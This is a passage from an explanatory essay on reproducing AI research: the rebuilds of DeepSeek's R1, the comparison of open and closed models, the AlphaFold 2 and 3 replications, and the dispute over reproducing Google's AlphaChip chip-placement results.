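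People therefore shaped R1 much more than they shaped R1-Zero. The expanded paper cautions that R1's vivid, first-person reasoning mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence. It puts the total cost of this training at $294,000, excluding the base model.

### Whether R1 replicated o1

OpenAI had not published o1's method, so R1 cannot be a reimplementation of it. Before R1, outside researchers had tried several ways to get similar results, including training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning and searching through possible steps as AlphaGo searches through moves. DeepSeek's team tried both and abandoned them. R1 shows that a model can reach o1's level without either technique, but OpenAI may have used them.

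Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen was in a position to know, but he did not disclose the rest of o1's method.

R1 supports the broader claim that reinforcement learning can turn a good language model into a much better reasoner. It also makes o1's scores more believable, since another laboratory reached similar ones a few months later. But if DeepSeek had failed, that would have been almost no evidence against OpenAI's claims, because OpenAI could have replied that DeepSeek was using the wrong method.

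### Rebuilding R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training code or data. Within days, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at Berkeley had released TinyZero, which applies R1-Zero's reinforcement learning approach to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30 of computing, they trained a model with three billion weights to try combinations, check them and start again. This was independent evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work, though results on a single number puzzle are poor evidence about contest mathematics.

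DeepSeek also applied R1-Zero's method to a smaller public model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and reported 47% on AIME 2024. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the same thing on the same model, but reached only 30% with plain GRPO, as reported in *DAPO* (2025). Other groups had similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

The team then looked for what was going wrong and made five changes, one after another:

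| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Also ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36% |
| Also raise the upper clip limit | 38% |
| Also penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Also give every token equal weight, however long the answer | 42% |
| Also replace questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50% |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47% |

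The last change brought the largest gain. If all 16 answers to a question are right, none is better than the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens with more questions as the model improves. The team's program therefore keeps drawing new questions until every question in the batch has both right and wrong answers. The table doesn't show what each change would contribute alone, because each row includes all the changes above it.

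The clip limit, ε, was one of the missing details. Most programs set it to 0.2, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one round but places no effective limit on a token at 0.9. The model soon produces fewer unusual ideas, and its answers become nearly identical. ByteDance's team raised the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek disclosed in the expanded paper that it had set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which allows the same 0.01 token to rise to 0.11, and warned that too low a value harms training. Leela's developers had a similar experience with AlphaZero's exploration constant.

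DeepSeek's ε may not explain the whole gap between 30% and 47%. The company gave that value for R1, not for the run on Alibaba's model. DeepSeek also trained on mathematics, programming and science questions, while ByteDance's team used only mathematics.

The January paper failed the strict test of rebuilding from the description, since a competent team followed it and fell 17 points short. The broader claim held up much better, as ByteDance's model rose from near 0% to 50% through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The team released its code and data so that others can rerun the experiment, whereas DeepSeek's list of released models does not include the one that scored 47%.

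The difference between 50% and 47% is about one problem in 30, too little to show that the new method is better. ByteDance's team also reports that it needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The steps are comparable in that both teams used 512 answers per step, but ByteDance's program also generates answers that it throws away. Both runs began with Alibaba's model, which came out after the 2024 contest, so any contest problems in its training data could have raised both scores.

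### When the copy learns from the original

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 in January 2025 to recreate the code and data that DeepSeek had withheld. By May it had trained a model with seven billion weights that scored about as well as a DeepSeek model of the same size. Both models had learned by distillation, from answers written by R1 or by the model that produced R1's training data.

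Distillation works very well. DeepSeek's paper compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-weight base model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Distillation from R1's training examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |

Although the distilled model has the better scores, it provides almost no evidence about whether DeepSeek's reinforcement learning works as described. If DeepSeek had secretly made R1 by hiring thousands of mathematicians to write out solutions, a student model trained on R1's answers would have scored just as well, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

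A distilled copy confirms that the original system writes useful solutions, although anyone with the weights can test that more directly. Training Open-R1's model also tested DeepSeek's separate claim that a small model can learn to reason from a large model's answers.

### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. If the accusation is true, R1 is a less independent confirmation of OpenAI's results, because part of its ability came from OpenAI's models.

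DeepSeek's January paper said the team had tried prompting models to write detailed examples of reasoning but did not name the models, which left room for suspicion. The expanded paper says that R1-Zero produced the examples and that human annotators and DeepSeek's V3 model rewrote them. DeepSeek also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledges in the paper that web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but maintains that it did not include them intentionally.

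OpenAI is in the best position to know how DeepSeek used its service, but it has asked the public to take its word. DeepSeek has given a detailed account, but outsiders can't check it without the base model's training data. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which counts in DeepSeek's favor because nobody could simply have copied it. DeepSeek could still have trained on OpenAI's final answers or on the output of older models.

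Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher who refereed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, argued that other laboratories' replications made it unlikely that DeepSeek had needed OpenAI's outputs. ByteDance's experiment supports his argument, since its model learned from problems and their answers, with no worked solutions from another model. But the Alibaba base model it started from had also learned from web text, which by 2024 included a great deal of AI writing. The experiments show that a laboratory can get large gains from reinforcement learning without copying another model's reasoning, but they cannot show whether DeepSeek did the same.

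### How quickly open models catch up

Open-weight models now match many closed ones within months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, compared models on a combined score from four benchmarks. It found that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, only in July 2024. In December 2024 they matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model, R1, arrived about four months after OpenAI first showed its own reasoning model, o1.

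In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. That score was enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI recruited former medalists to mark its model's solutions. In November, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that the model had also solved five of the six. DeepSeek had trained one model to find mistakes in proofs and used it to train another to write proofs.

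DeepSeekMath-V2 made the July announcements more plausible and gave outsiders a model of similar ability to test. It did not replicate either company's method, and neither company had published enough detail for others to do so. DeepSeek also ran its test after solutions to the problems had appeared online, while the two companies announced their results within days of the contest.

Estimates of the average lag depend on which tests are used. The research organization Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months.

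*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, and the gap was smallest around the release of R1. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks partly because developers can tune their models to the questions or accidentally include them in the training data. An open model that matches a closed one on a famous benchmark may therefore be further behind in general than that benchmark suggests.

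The lag is also a poor guide to abilities that no benchmark covers yet. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up." When a company announces such an ability, outsiders may have to wait months before they can study it in an open model.

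## Protein structure prediction: rebuilding AlphaFold

Benchmark questions can leak into a language model's training data. Since 1994, researchers who predict protein structures have reduced this problem by holding a contest on proteins whose structures are not yet public.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does in a cell. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but working out the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists had by then worked out the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for 50 years.

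### A contest with hidden answers

John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) contest because some reported successes seemed to involve proteins whose structures the predictors already knew. Every two years, the organizers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet released or, in some cases, not yet determined. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

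The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. For example, percentages of 60, 80, 92 and 96 would give a score of 82. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that a score of about 20 is mostly random and a score of about 50 means the overall shape is right. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

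In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best team.

The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the then anonymous team was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow." Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, could check this using X-ray data for a protein whose structure they had failed to determine for almost ten years. A good enough prediction would give them the starting point they needed to interpret the data, and nobody could have leaked the answer because nobody knew it. With AlphaFold 2's predictions, they solved the structure readily.

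Outsiders had therefore confirmed DeepMind's claim about its system before they could run or rebuild the program. But the organizers saw only the predictions, not how DeepMind produced them. DeepMind had also entered as a human team rather than an automatic server, so the score measures the program and its operators together.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too.

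The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It passes information between them in 48 blocks of calculation. Some of these calculations work on three amino acids at a time, because the distances between any three points must form a triangle. Another part of the network then places each amino acid in space and adjusts its position and rotation. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

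DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and then used it to predict about 350,000 more. It kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the archive's structures, a technique called self-distillation.

### RoseTTAFold

After the contest, DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 at a conference but did not publish the details for months. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, tried to build something similar from that description. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five ideas they took from DeepMind's talk, such as working directly from the aligned sequences. They tried different combinations of these ideas and added one of their own, updating the three-dimensional coordinates alongside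 the two tables instead of afterwards.

The resulting program, RoseTTAFold, did better on the 2020 contest proteins than every team except DeepMind. Those proteins were no longer a blind test, so the group also entered a continuous contest called CAMEO, which tests automatic servers on new structures as experimenters submit them to the Protein Data Bank. Over five weeks and 69 medium and hard proteins, RoseTTAFold beat all the other servers in the comparison.

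RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested that this was because their hardware had limited the size of their network, or because DeepMind had used far more computation for each prediction. The second explanation now looks weaker, because Jumper and colleagues later found that AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate without a step that made it eight times slower.

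RoseTTAFold shows that another group could get a large improvement from DeepMind's general approach. It is not a strict reimplementation, because there was no full description to follow. The RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold papers both appeared on July 15, 2021.

### OpenFold

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's prediction code and weights but withheld the training code and the prepared sequence alignments. Several teams set out to supply what was missing. *HelixFold* (2022) describes one such rebuild and credits another, Uni-Fold, with the first version that others could train.

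The most thorough check came from a team led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team copied the network exactly, so that DeepMind's weights run in their program and vice versa. This let them check the network separately from the training. They then recreated the training data and trained the model from scratch, which took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or seven weeks on their 44 GPUs.

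*OpenProteinSet*, the paper on the recreated data, compares the two systems on 90 protein segments from the 2022 CASP contest. OpenFold's average GDT-TS was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the segments. (Neither figure is comparable with the 92.4 from 2020, which was a median for different proteins.)

However, OpenFold was not fully independent, because it learned partly by distillation from AlphaFold. The team used DeepMind's weights to generate the extra 270,000 predicted structures because training a network of their own to do this would have cost too much. The team's smaller experiments are better evidence because they used only experimentally determined structures and still produced accurate models.

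A team with enough money for only one training run could have wrongly reported that AlphaFold 2 did not replicate. When Ahdritz and colleagues tested DeepMind's published training procedure five times, the network learned quickly in two runs, late in two and never in one. The procedure caps very large errors in about 90% of training batches. Most errors are very large early in training, so the capped batches teach the network little. When the researchers instead capped errors in about 90% of the examples within each batch, the network learned quickly in all 15 runs. They could not tell whether the original problem came from DeepMind's method or a bug in their own code.

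### How much data the method needs

Because OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time, the team could retrain it many times on less data. The table shows average accuracy on nearly 200 CAMEO proteins, measured by lDDT, which compares the distances between nearby amino acids in the predicted and real structures. A perfect score is 1.

| Training data | Accuracy (lDDT) |
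|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.83 |
| 10,000 protein chains chosen at random | 0.81 |
| 1,000 protein chains chosen at random | 0.64 |
| Half of the known fold types | 0.79 |
| A tenth of the known fold types | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of the known fold types | 0.57 |
| Mostly proteins made of helices | 0.69 |
| Mostly proteins made of flat sheets | 0.71 |

These runs were short, and the fully trained model scores about 0.90. Training on 10,000 chains, less than 8% of the data, worked almost as well as training on the full set. The variety of folds mattered more than the number of chains. A model trained on a tenth of the fold types, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains.

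Ahdritz and colleagues report that the model trained on 1,000 chains scored higher than the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest, and conclude that the new design needs about a hundredth as much data. The two scores come from different proteins, so the factor of 100 is rough. The method also still relies on very large databases of related sequences, which contain many clues about structure, so the result may not carry over to molecules without known related sequences.

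Other researchers have used the rebuild to look for memorization. Some proteins switch between two very different shapes, and AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both. DeepMind's training files were not public, so *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* used OpenFold's list of training proteins as a substitute and found that it included both shapes of every protein in the sample. Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 without the alternative shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that their version predicted 57% of alternative shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but consistently failed on fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold 2's apparent ability to predict these switches therefore probably came from having both shapes in its training data.

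### AlphaFold 3 without its code

On May 8, 2024, Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3 by DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off. The system predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including potential drugs. This time the companies released neither code nor weights. Outsiders could use a website that limited them to ten predictions a day, non-commercial purposes, and a fixed list of small molecules.

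In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to Nature's editors, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that nobody could test the AlphaFold3 paper's central claim about new drug-like molecules. The paper included pseudocode, but they expected turning it into a working program to take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

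In a reply printed in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code after weighing factors such as biosecurity, and that pseudocode can support reproducibility in such cases. But according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, said the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. Isomorphic was also using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, which gave the companies a commercial reason to withhold the code.

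In an editorial, Nature argued that journals should work with companies to get more of their research published, because most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal. AlQuraishi called this a double standard, since academics have to provide their code. His criticism is fair, but the editorial was also partly right, because outsiders would have had much less to rebuild from without the paper and its pseudocode.

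After more than 500 scientists had signed the letter, the companies promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They released it on November 11, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported. The package (Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*) contains the code for making predictions. Researchers have to request the weights through a form (Google's *AlphaFold 3*), which states that access is at the company's "sole discretion" and excludes commercial use.

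The release at least made reruns possible. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that the prediction AlphaFold 3 ranks first can change with the type of chip, even with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

### How the AlphaFold 3 rebuilds compare

By then other teams were building their own versions. Chai-1 came from the startup Chai Discovery, Boltz-1 from researchers at MIT, HelixFold3 from Baidu and Protenix from ByteDance. AlQuraishi's group and its partners followed with OpenFold3 in 2025. According to *AI-enabled protein design facilitates future plant research and crop breeding*, a 2026 review, the first four replicate most of what AlphaFold 3 can do.

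*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* compares Boltz-1 with AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead in overall accuracy, probably because it handled DNA and RNA better. For proteins bound to other proteins or to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. The paper also tests whether the predictions are physically possible, for instance that atoms do not overlap. About 58% of AlphaFold 3's predictions passed, compared with 43% of Boltz-1's and 27% of Chai-1's. Boltz-1x, a modified version of Boltz-1, passed 97% of the time.

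Tests by other researchers have found a wider gap for immune proteins. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* (July 2026) covers antibodies and T-cell receptors, which recognize foreign molecules. AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on all three kinds of complex in the study. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 correctly docked antibodies to their targets 47.9% of the time on the shared benchmark FoldBench, well ahead of the other models. Antibody docking is hard to predict because an antibody and its target have usually not evolved together, so related sequences give few clues about how they fit. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* (July 2026) ranks the newer Boltz-2 above Boltz-1 but slightly below AlphaFold 3.

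Protenix may have closed the gap. In February 2026 ByteDance released Protenix-v1 and claimed that it was the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 with the same training cutoff, model size and computing per prediction, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). That comparison is the developers' own. *Blitz* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, gives separate evidence that Protenix is at least a strong rebuild, though it does not compare it with AlphaFold 3 in the same table. The ranges are confidence intervals, and higher scores are better:

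| Measure | Boltz-1x | Protenix |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone accuracy (lDDT) | 0.888–0.897 | 0.902–0.912 |
| Fit between molecules (DockQ) | 0.372–0.403 | 0.391–0.424 |

Protenix is clearly ahead on the backbone, but the intervals for the fit between molecules overlap.

Rankings can also change with the number of attempts each system gets. These programs start from random noise, so users often run them many times and keep the prediction that the program rates highest. The July study of immune proteins used 20 random seeds per complex, while *PoseX* (2025), a benchmark for small molecules, ran AlphaFold 3 with only one.

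Extra attempts can make up for an older model. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) describes entering AlphaFold 3 in the 2024 contest using only the public website. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein complexes, but the advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 was run a very large number of times. This does not contradict DeepMind, which had reported only a small gain for proteins and made its main claim about other molecules.

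### A successor that outsiders cannot test

On February 10, 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a drug-design system, IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report. The company reported that IsoDDE outperforms Boltz-2 and slower physics-based methods at predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein, and that it works on molecules very different from its training data. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* quotes AlQuraishi, who called the system a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details."

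Isomorphic has not released the system and has no plans to disclose how it works. Outsiders therefore cannot test the system to check its reported scores, and as with OpenAI's o1, a failed attempt to match them would prove little. Drug companies that work with Isomorphic may learn how well its tools perform, but Isomorphic has built different versions for them.

Researchers also disagree about what produced the gains. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so extra data may have helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential because his own team is still improving its results with public data. If Corso's team matches IsoDDE with public data alone, it will show that private data isn't needed for such accuracy.

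### Why replication went comparatively well

The archive of protein structures and the main sequence databases are public, so OpenFold's team did not have to guess what data AlphaFold 2 had learned from, though it still had to prepare that data. The teams rebuilding GPT-2 and GPT-3 had to guess what those models had been trained on.

The computing was also affordable. OpenFold used 50,000 GPU-hours, a substantial expense for a university, but Meta's OPT run used more than a million. Even the short OpenFold runs produced predictions accurate enough to show early whether the method was working.

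Laboratories keep determining new protein structures, which gives CASP and CAMEO a steady supply of test proteins whose structures no developer has seen. A rebuild and the original model can be tested on the same proteins, so neither team has to trust the other's choice of test.

Many people also wanted the rebuilds for their own work. AlphaFold 3's license excludes drug companies, while Boltz-1 and Protenix-v1 allow commercial use. Woody Sherman, the founder of a drug company, chairs the OpenFold project's executive committee, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Such users have a reason to look for errors after the rebuild is finished, because a wrong structure can waste months of laboratory work.

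## Chip design: the disputed attempts to reproduce Google's placement method

Companies keep their newest chip designs secret, so chip designers, unlike protein researchers, have no public archive or blind contest for them. In 2021 Google announced that its AI could lay out parts of a chip as well as human experts, but it did not release most of the designs used to train and test it. Outsiders who tried to reproduce the result got worse layouts, and the two sides still disagree about why.

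### The task and Google's method

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller. Each block contains macros, which are large components such as memories, and far more standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. The designer has to place the macros so that the wires are short, because long wires slow the signals. The placement also has to avoid congestion, which occurs when too many wires pass through the same area. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) report that human designers revise a layout for months and can wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each version.

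Google's method, which the company named AlphaChip in 2024, treats placement as a game. A neural network puts the macros on a grid one at a time. A second program then arranges the standard cells in clusters, pulling connected parts together and pushing overlapping ones apart. Only then does the network get a reward, which is higher when this cost is lower:

cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

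Wirelength is an estimate based on the distances between connected parts. Congestion and density are averages over the most crowded parts of the grid, and λ and γ are their weights. Engineers call the combined measure a proxy cost because it stands in for speed and power use, which they can measure only after wiring the block. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes AlphaChip as needing many attempts to learn.

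Mirhoseini's team pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks, then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block. The team reported that the resulting layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics."

The paper's main results cover five blocks. AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst delay than the human layouts on all five, shorter wires on three and lower power use on three, but more horizontal congestion on four. RePlAce, an academic placement program, produced layouts with shorter wires than AlphaChip's on three blocks but a larger worst delay on all five. These results better support describing AlphaChip's layouts as comparable than as superior.

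### Simulated annealing and "Stronger Baselines"

The Google team also reported beating simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. An annealing program starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with this probability:

chance of keeping a worse layout = e^(−increase in cost ÷ temperature)

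The temperature is a number that the program gradually lowers. If a swap raises the cost by 0.02, the program keeps it 37% of the time at a temperature of 0.02 but only 2% of the time at 0.005. Accepting some bad changes early helps the program escape layouts that no single change can improve. The program needs no training data.

Some Google researchers thought the team had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of annealing. In an internal manuscript known as "Stronger Baselines," which leaked in 2022, they reported that a stronger version beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, quote a Google review committee's finding that the manuscript's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments." They also say they gave the committee short scripts that let AlphaChip beat the stronger version. Outsiders cannot check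 either side's results on Google's private blocks.

### The San Diego study

Andrew Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng, chip-design researchers at the University of California, San Diego, led the main outside attempt to reproduce Google's method. Google had released a version of its code, called Circuit Training, in January 2022. *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement* (Mirhoseini and Goldie, 2022) presented it as an open-source version of the published method.

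Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that two important functions, one that calculated the proxy cost and one that placed the standard cells, were available only as compiled programs, which people can run but not read. The team worked out what both did and wrote open versions. It also had to write its own annealing program, following the description in "Stronger Baselines."

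The cost weights λ and γ also differed between the paper and the code. Both were 0.01 in the paper, but the code used 0.5 and 1.0, and Google's engineers advised 0.5 for both. For one typical AlphaChip layout in the study, wirelength was 0.105, congestion 0.949 and density 0.525. With weights of 0.5, congestion makes up more than half of the cost. With weights of 0.01, wirelength makes up almost 90%, so anyone who combined the paper's weights with the released cost function would have trained the network toward a different goal.

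The team tested three circuits: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool (324). It prepared each for two manufacturing processes, 45 nanometres and the newer 12 nanometres. It compared AlphaChip with annealing, RePlAce, human experts, a commercial tool from Cadence and a new program from Nvidia. The table shows the length of the finished wiring as a percentage of AlphaChip's, so a number below 100 means shorter wiring.

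| Circuit | Annealing | RePlAce | Human experts | Commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 82 | 94 | 96 | 83 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 84 | 89 | 70 | 63 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 102 | No result | 87 | 83 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 93 | 104 | 106 | 87 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 73 | 80 | 64 | 59 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 99 | No result | 89 | 82 |

AlphaChip did better on timing, with a smaller total delay than annealing in four of the six cases and the smallest of all on the 45-nanometre Ariane. But annealing reached a lower proxy cost in four of the six cases, which is harder to dismiss because AlphaChip trains specifically to lower that cost. Annealing also did so on all 17 circuits from an older public benchmark.

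On 15 of those 17 older circuits, AlphaChip's wires were longer in the San Diego runs than in "Stronger Baselines". Google's internal critics therefore got better results from AlphaChip than the San Diego team did, which suggests that the team's runs understated what AlphaChip can do.

### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego team did not run their method. Their main objection is that the team skipped pre-training. The Nature paper mentions pre-training 37 times and shows that a network without it needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. They exaggerate when they compare the San Diego study to testing a version of AlphaGo that has never seen a game of Go, because the San Diego team did train the network on each test circuit. But the Google team had called pre-training essential before anyone tried to reproduce the work, so they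 did not invent the objection afterwards.

Goldie and colleagues also object that the San Diego team used too little compute. The team used eight GPUs and 26 collectors, the processes that try out layouts to provide training examples, while Google had used 16 GPUs and 512 collectors. The team published training records for four of its six cases, and Goldie and colleagues argue that training stopped too early in all four. The error was still falling in two of them and had jumped partway through in the other two.

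The critics also tested circuits designed for older 45- and 12-nanometre processes. Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where congestion appears at lower densities, so the weights in the cost function may need adjusting for older processes. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the exact 45-nanometre circuit files without receiving them. The 12-nanometre files were proprietary, so Google could not rerun the critics' published comparison.

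Their other evidence is an internal Google comparison from May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. If AlphaChip and the first tool had been equally good, AlphaChip would have won at least 13 of the 17 decided comparisons only about 2.5% of the time. Google cannot publish the details because the vendors' licenses forbid it.

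Google has also manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Goldie and colleagues count 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium (the next TPU generation) and seven in Axion (a general-purpose processor). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own most advanced chips. Before Google released the code, a second team at the company reproduced the *Nature* results, first with the original program and then with its own reimplementation. That is better evidence than a repeat by the original authors, but the team was not independent of Google and used circuits that outsiders don't have.

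### The updated assessment

In December 2025 a journal accepted an updated assessment by Cheng and colleagues, which addresses these objections one by one. They list no remaining gaps, but some differences from Google's procedure are still there:

| Google's objection | What the San Diego team changed | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used Google's pre-trained weights and also pre-trained its own networks | Its own networks saw only variants of the test circuits, not 20 different blocks |
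| Too little compute | Raised the number of collectors from 26 to 256 | Google used 512, and twice as many GPUs |
| Training stopped early | Doubled the training length and repeated failed runs | Training still fails on some large circuits |
| Old circuits | Added 7-nanometre circuits, including one based on Google's public Ariane file | No TPU blocks |
| Rewritten functions | Used Google's own compiled functions for the main results | Nothing important |

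The new study defends its use of eight GPUs by quoting a 2022 paper in which Google's researchers recommended the batch size that this setup allows. It also reports that using more than 256 collectors adds little speed. All its code and data are public, which answers the complaint about missing files.

The replication paper concludes that simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip. On a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, ten annealing runs averaged 0.90 metres of wire, while five AlphaChip runs without pre-training, which differed in their starting information, averaged 0.99 metres. Annealing's clear advantage on this circuit was in wire length, since power use was almost identical and the timing results overlapped. Across the three main circuits, the commercial tool's wires were 8% to 30% shorter than those of the best AlphaChip version. However, AlphaChip roughly matched the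 human layout on Ariane and slightly beat annealing on MemPool.

On Ariane, networks took about the same time to reach a good layout with or without pre-training, whereas Google's researchers had reported a fivefold speedup. But on a circuit four times as large, with 532 macros, training failed without pre-training and succeeded with it, so Google was right that omitting it can cause training to fail. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip took far longer than annealing on that circuit and produced a layout with a higher proxy cost.

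The update also reversed one of the San Diego team's criticisms. The 2023 study had found that AlphaChip relied on a commercial tool's placement of the cells, which the Nature paper hadn't mentioned, and that its wires were 7% to 10% longer without that placement. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was contrived, because the team had placed every component at a single point, and that removing the placement information did no harm in their own test on a TPU block. When the San Diego team repeated its experiment with newer code and longer training, it also found no harm.

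Another criticism, that the proxy cost is a poor guide to the finished chip, also held up. If a program optimizes a poor guide, it can lower the proxy cost without improving the chip. The San Diego team ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts by proxy cost and by measures of the finished chip, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The ranking by proxy cost scored 0.40 against wire length and 0.32 against power, but only 0.09 against total delay. Goldie and colleagues had replied to similar figures in 2023 that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning, and that the team had looked only at layouts with low costs. Leaving out bad layouts does tend to weaken a correlation, but designers choose among good layouts, and for those the proxy cost was a poor guide to timing.

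Several outside researchers replicated the study's annealing results, which makes that baseline more trustworthy but does not confirm the AlphaChip runs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outsiders who had published a successful reproduction of the Nature claims.

### Nature's review and the accusations

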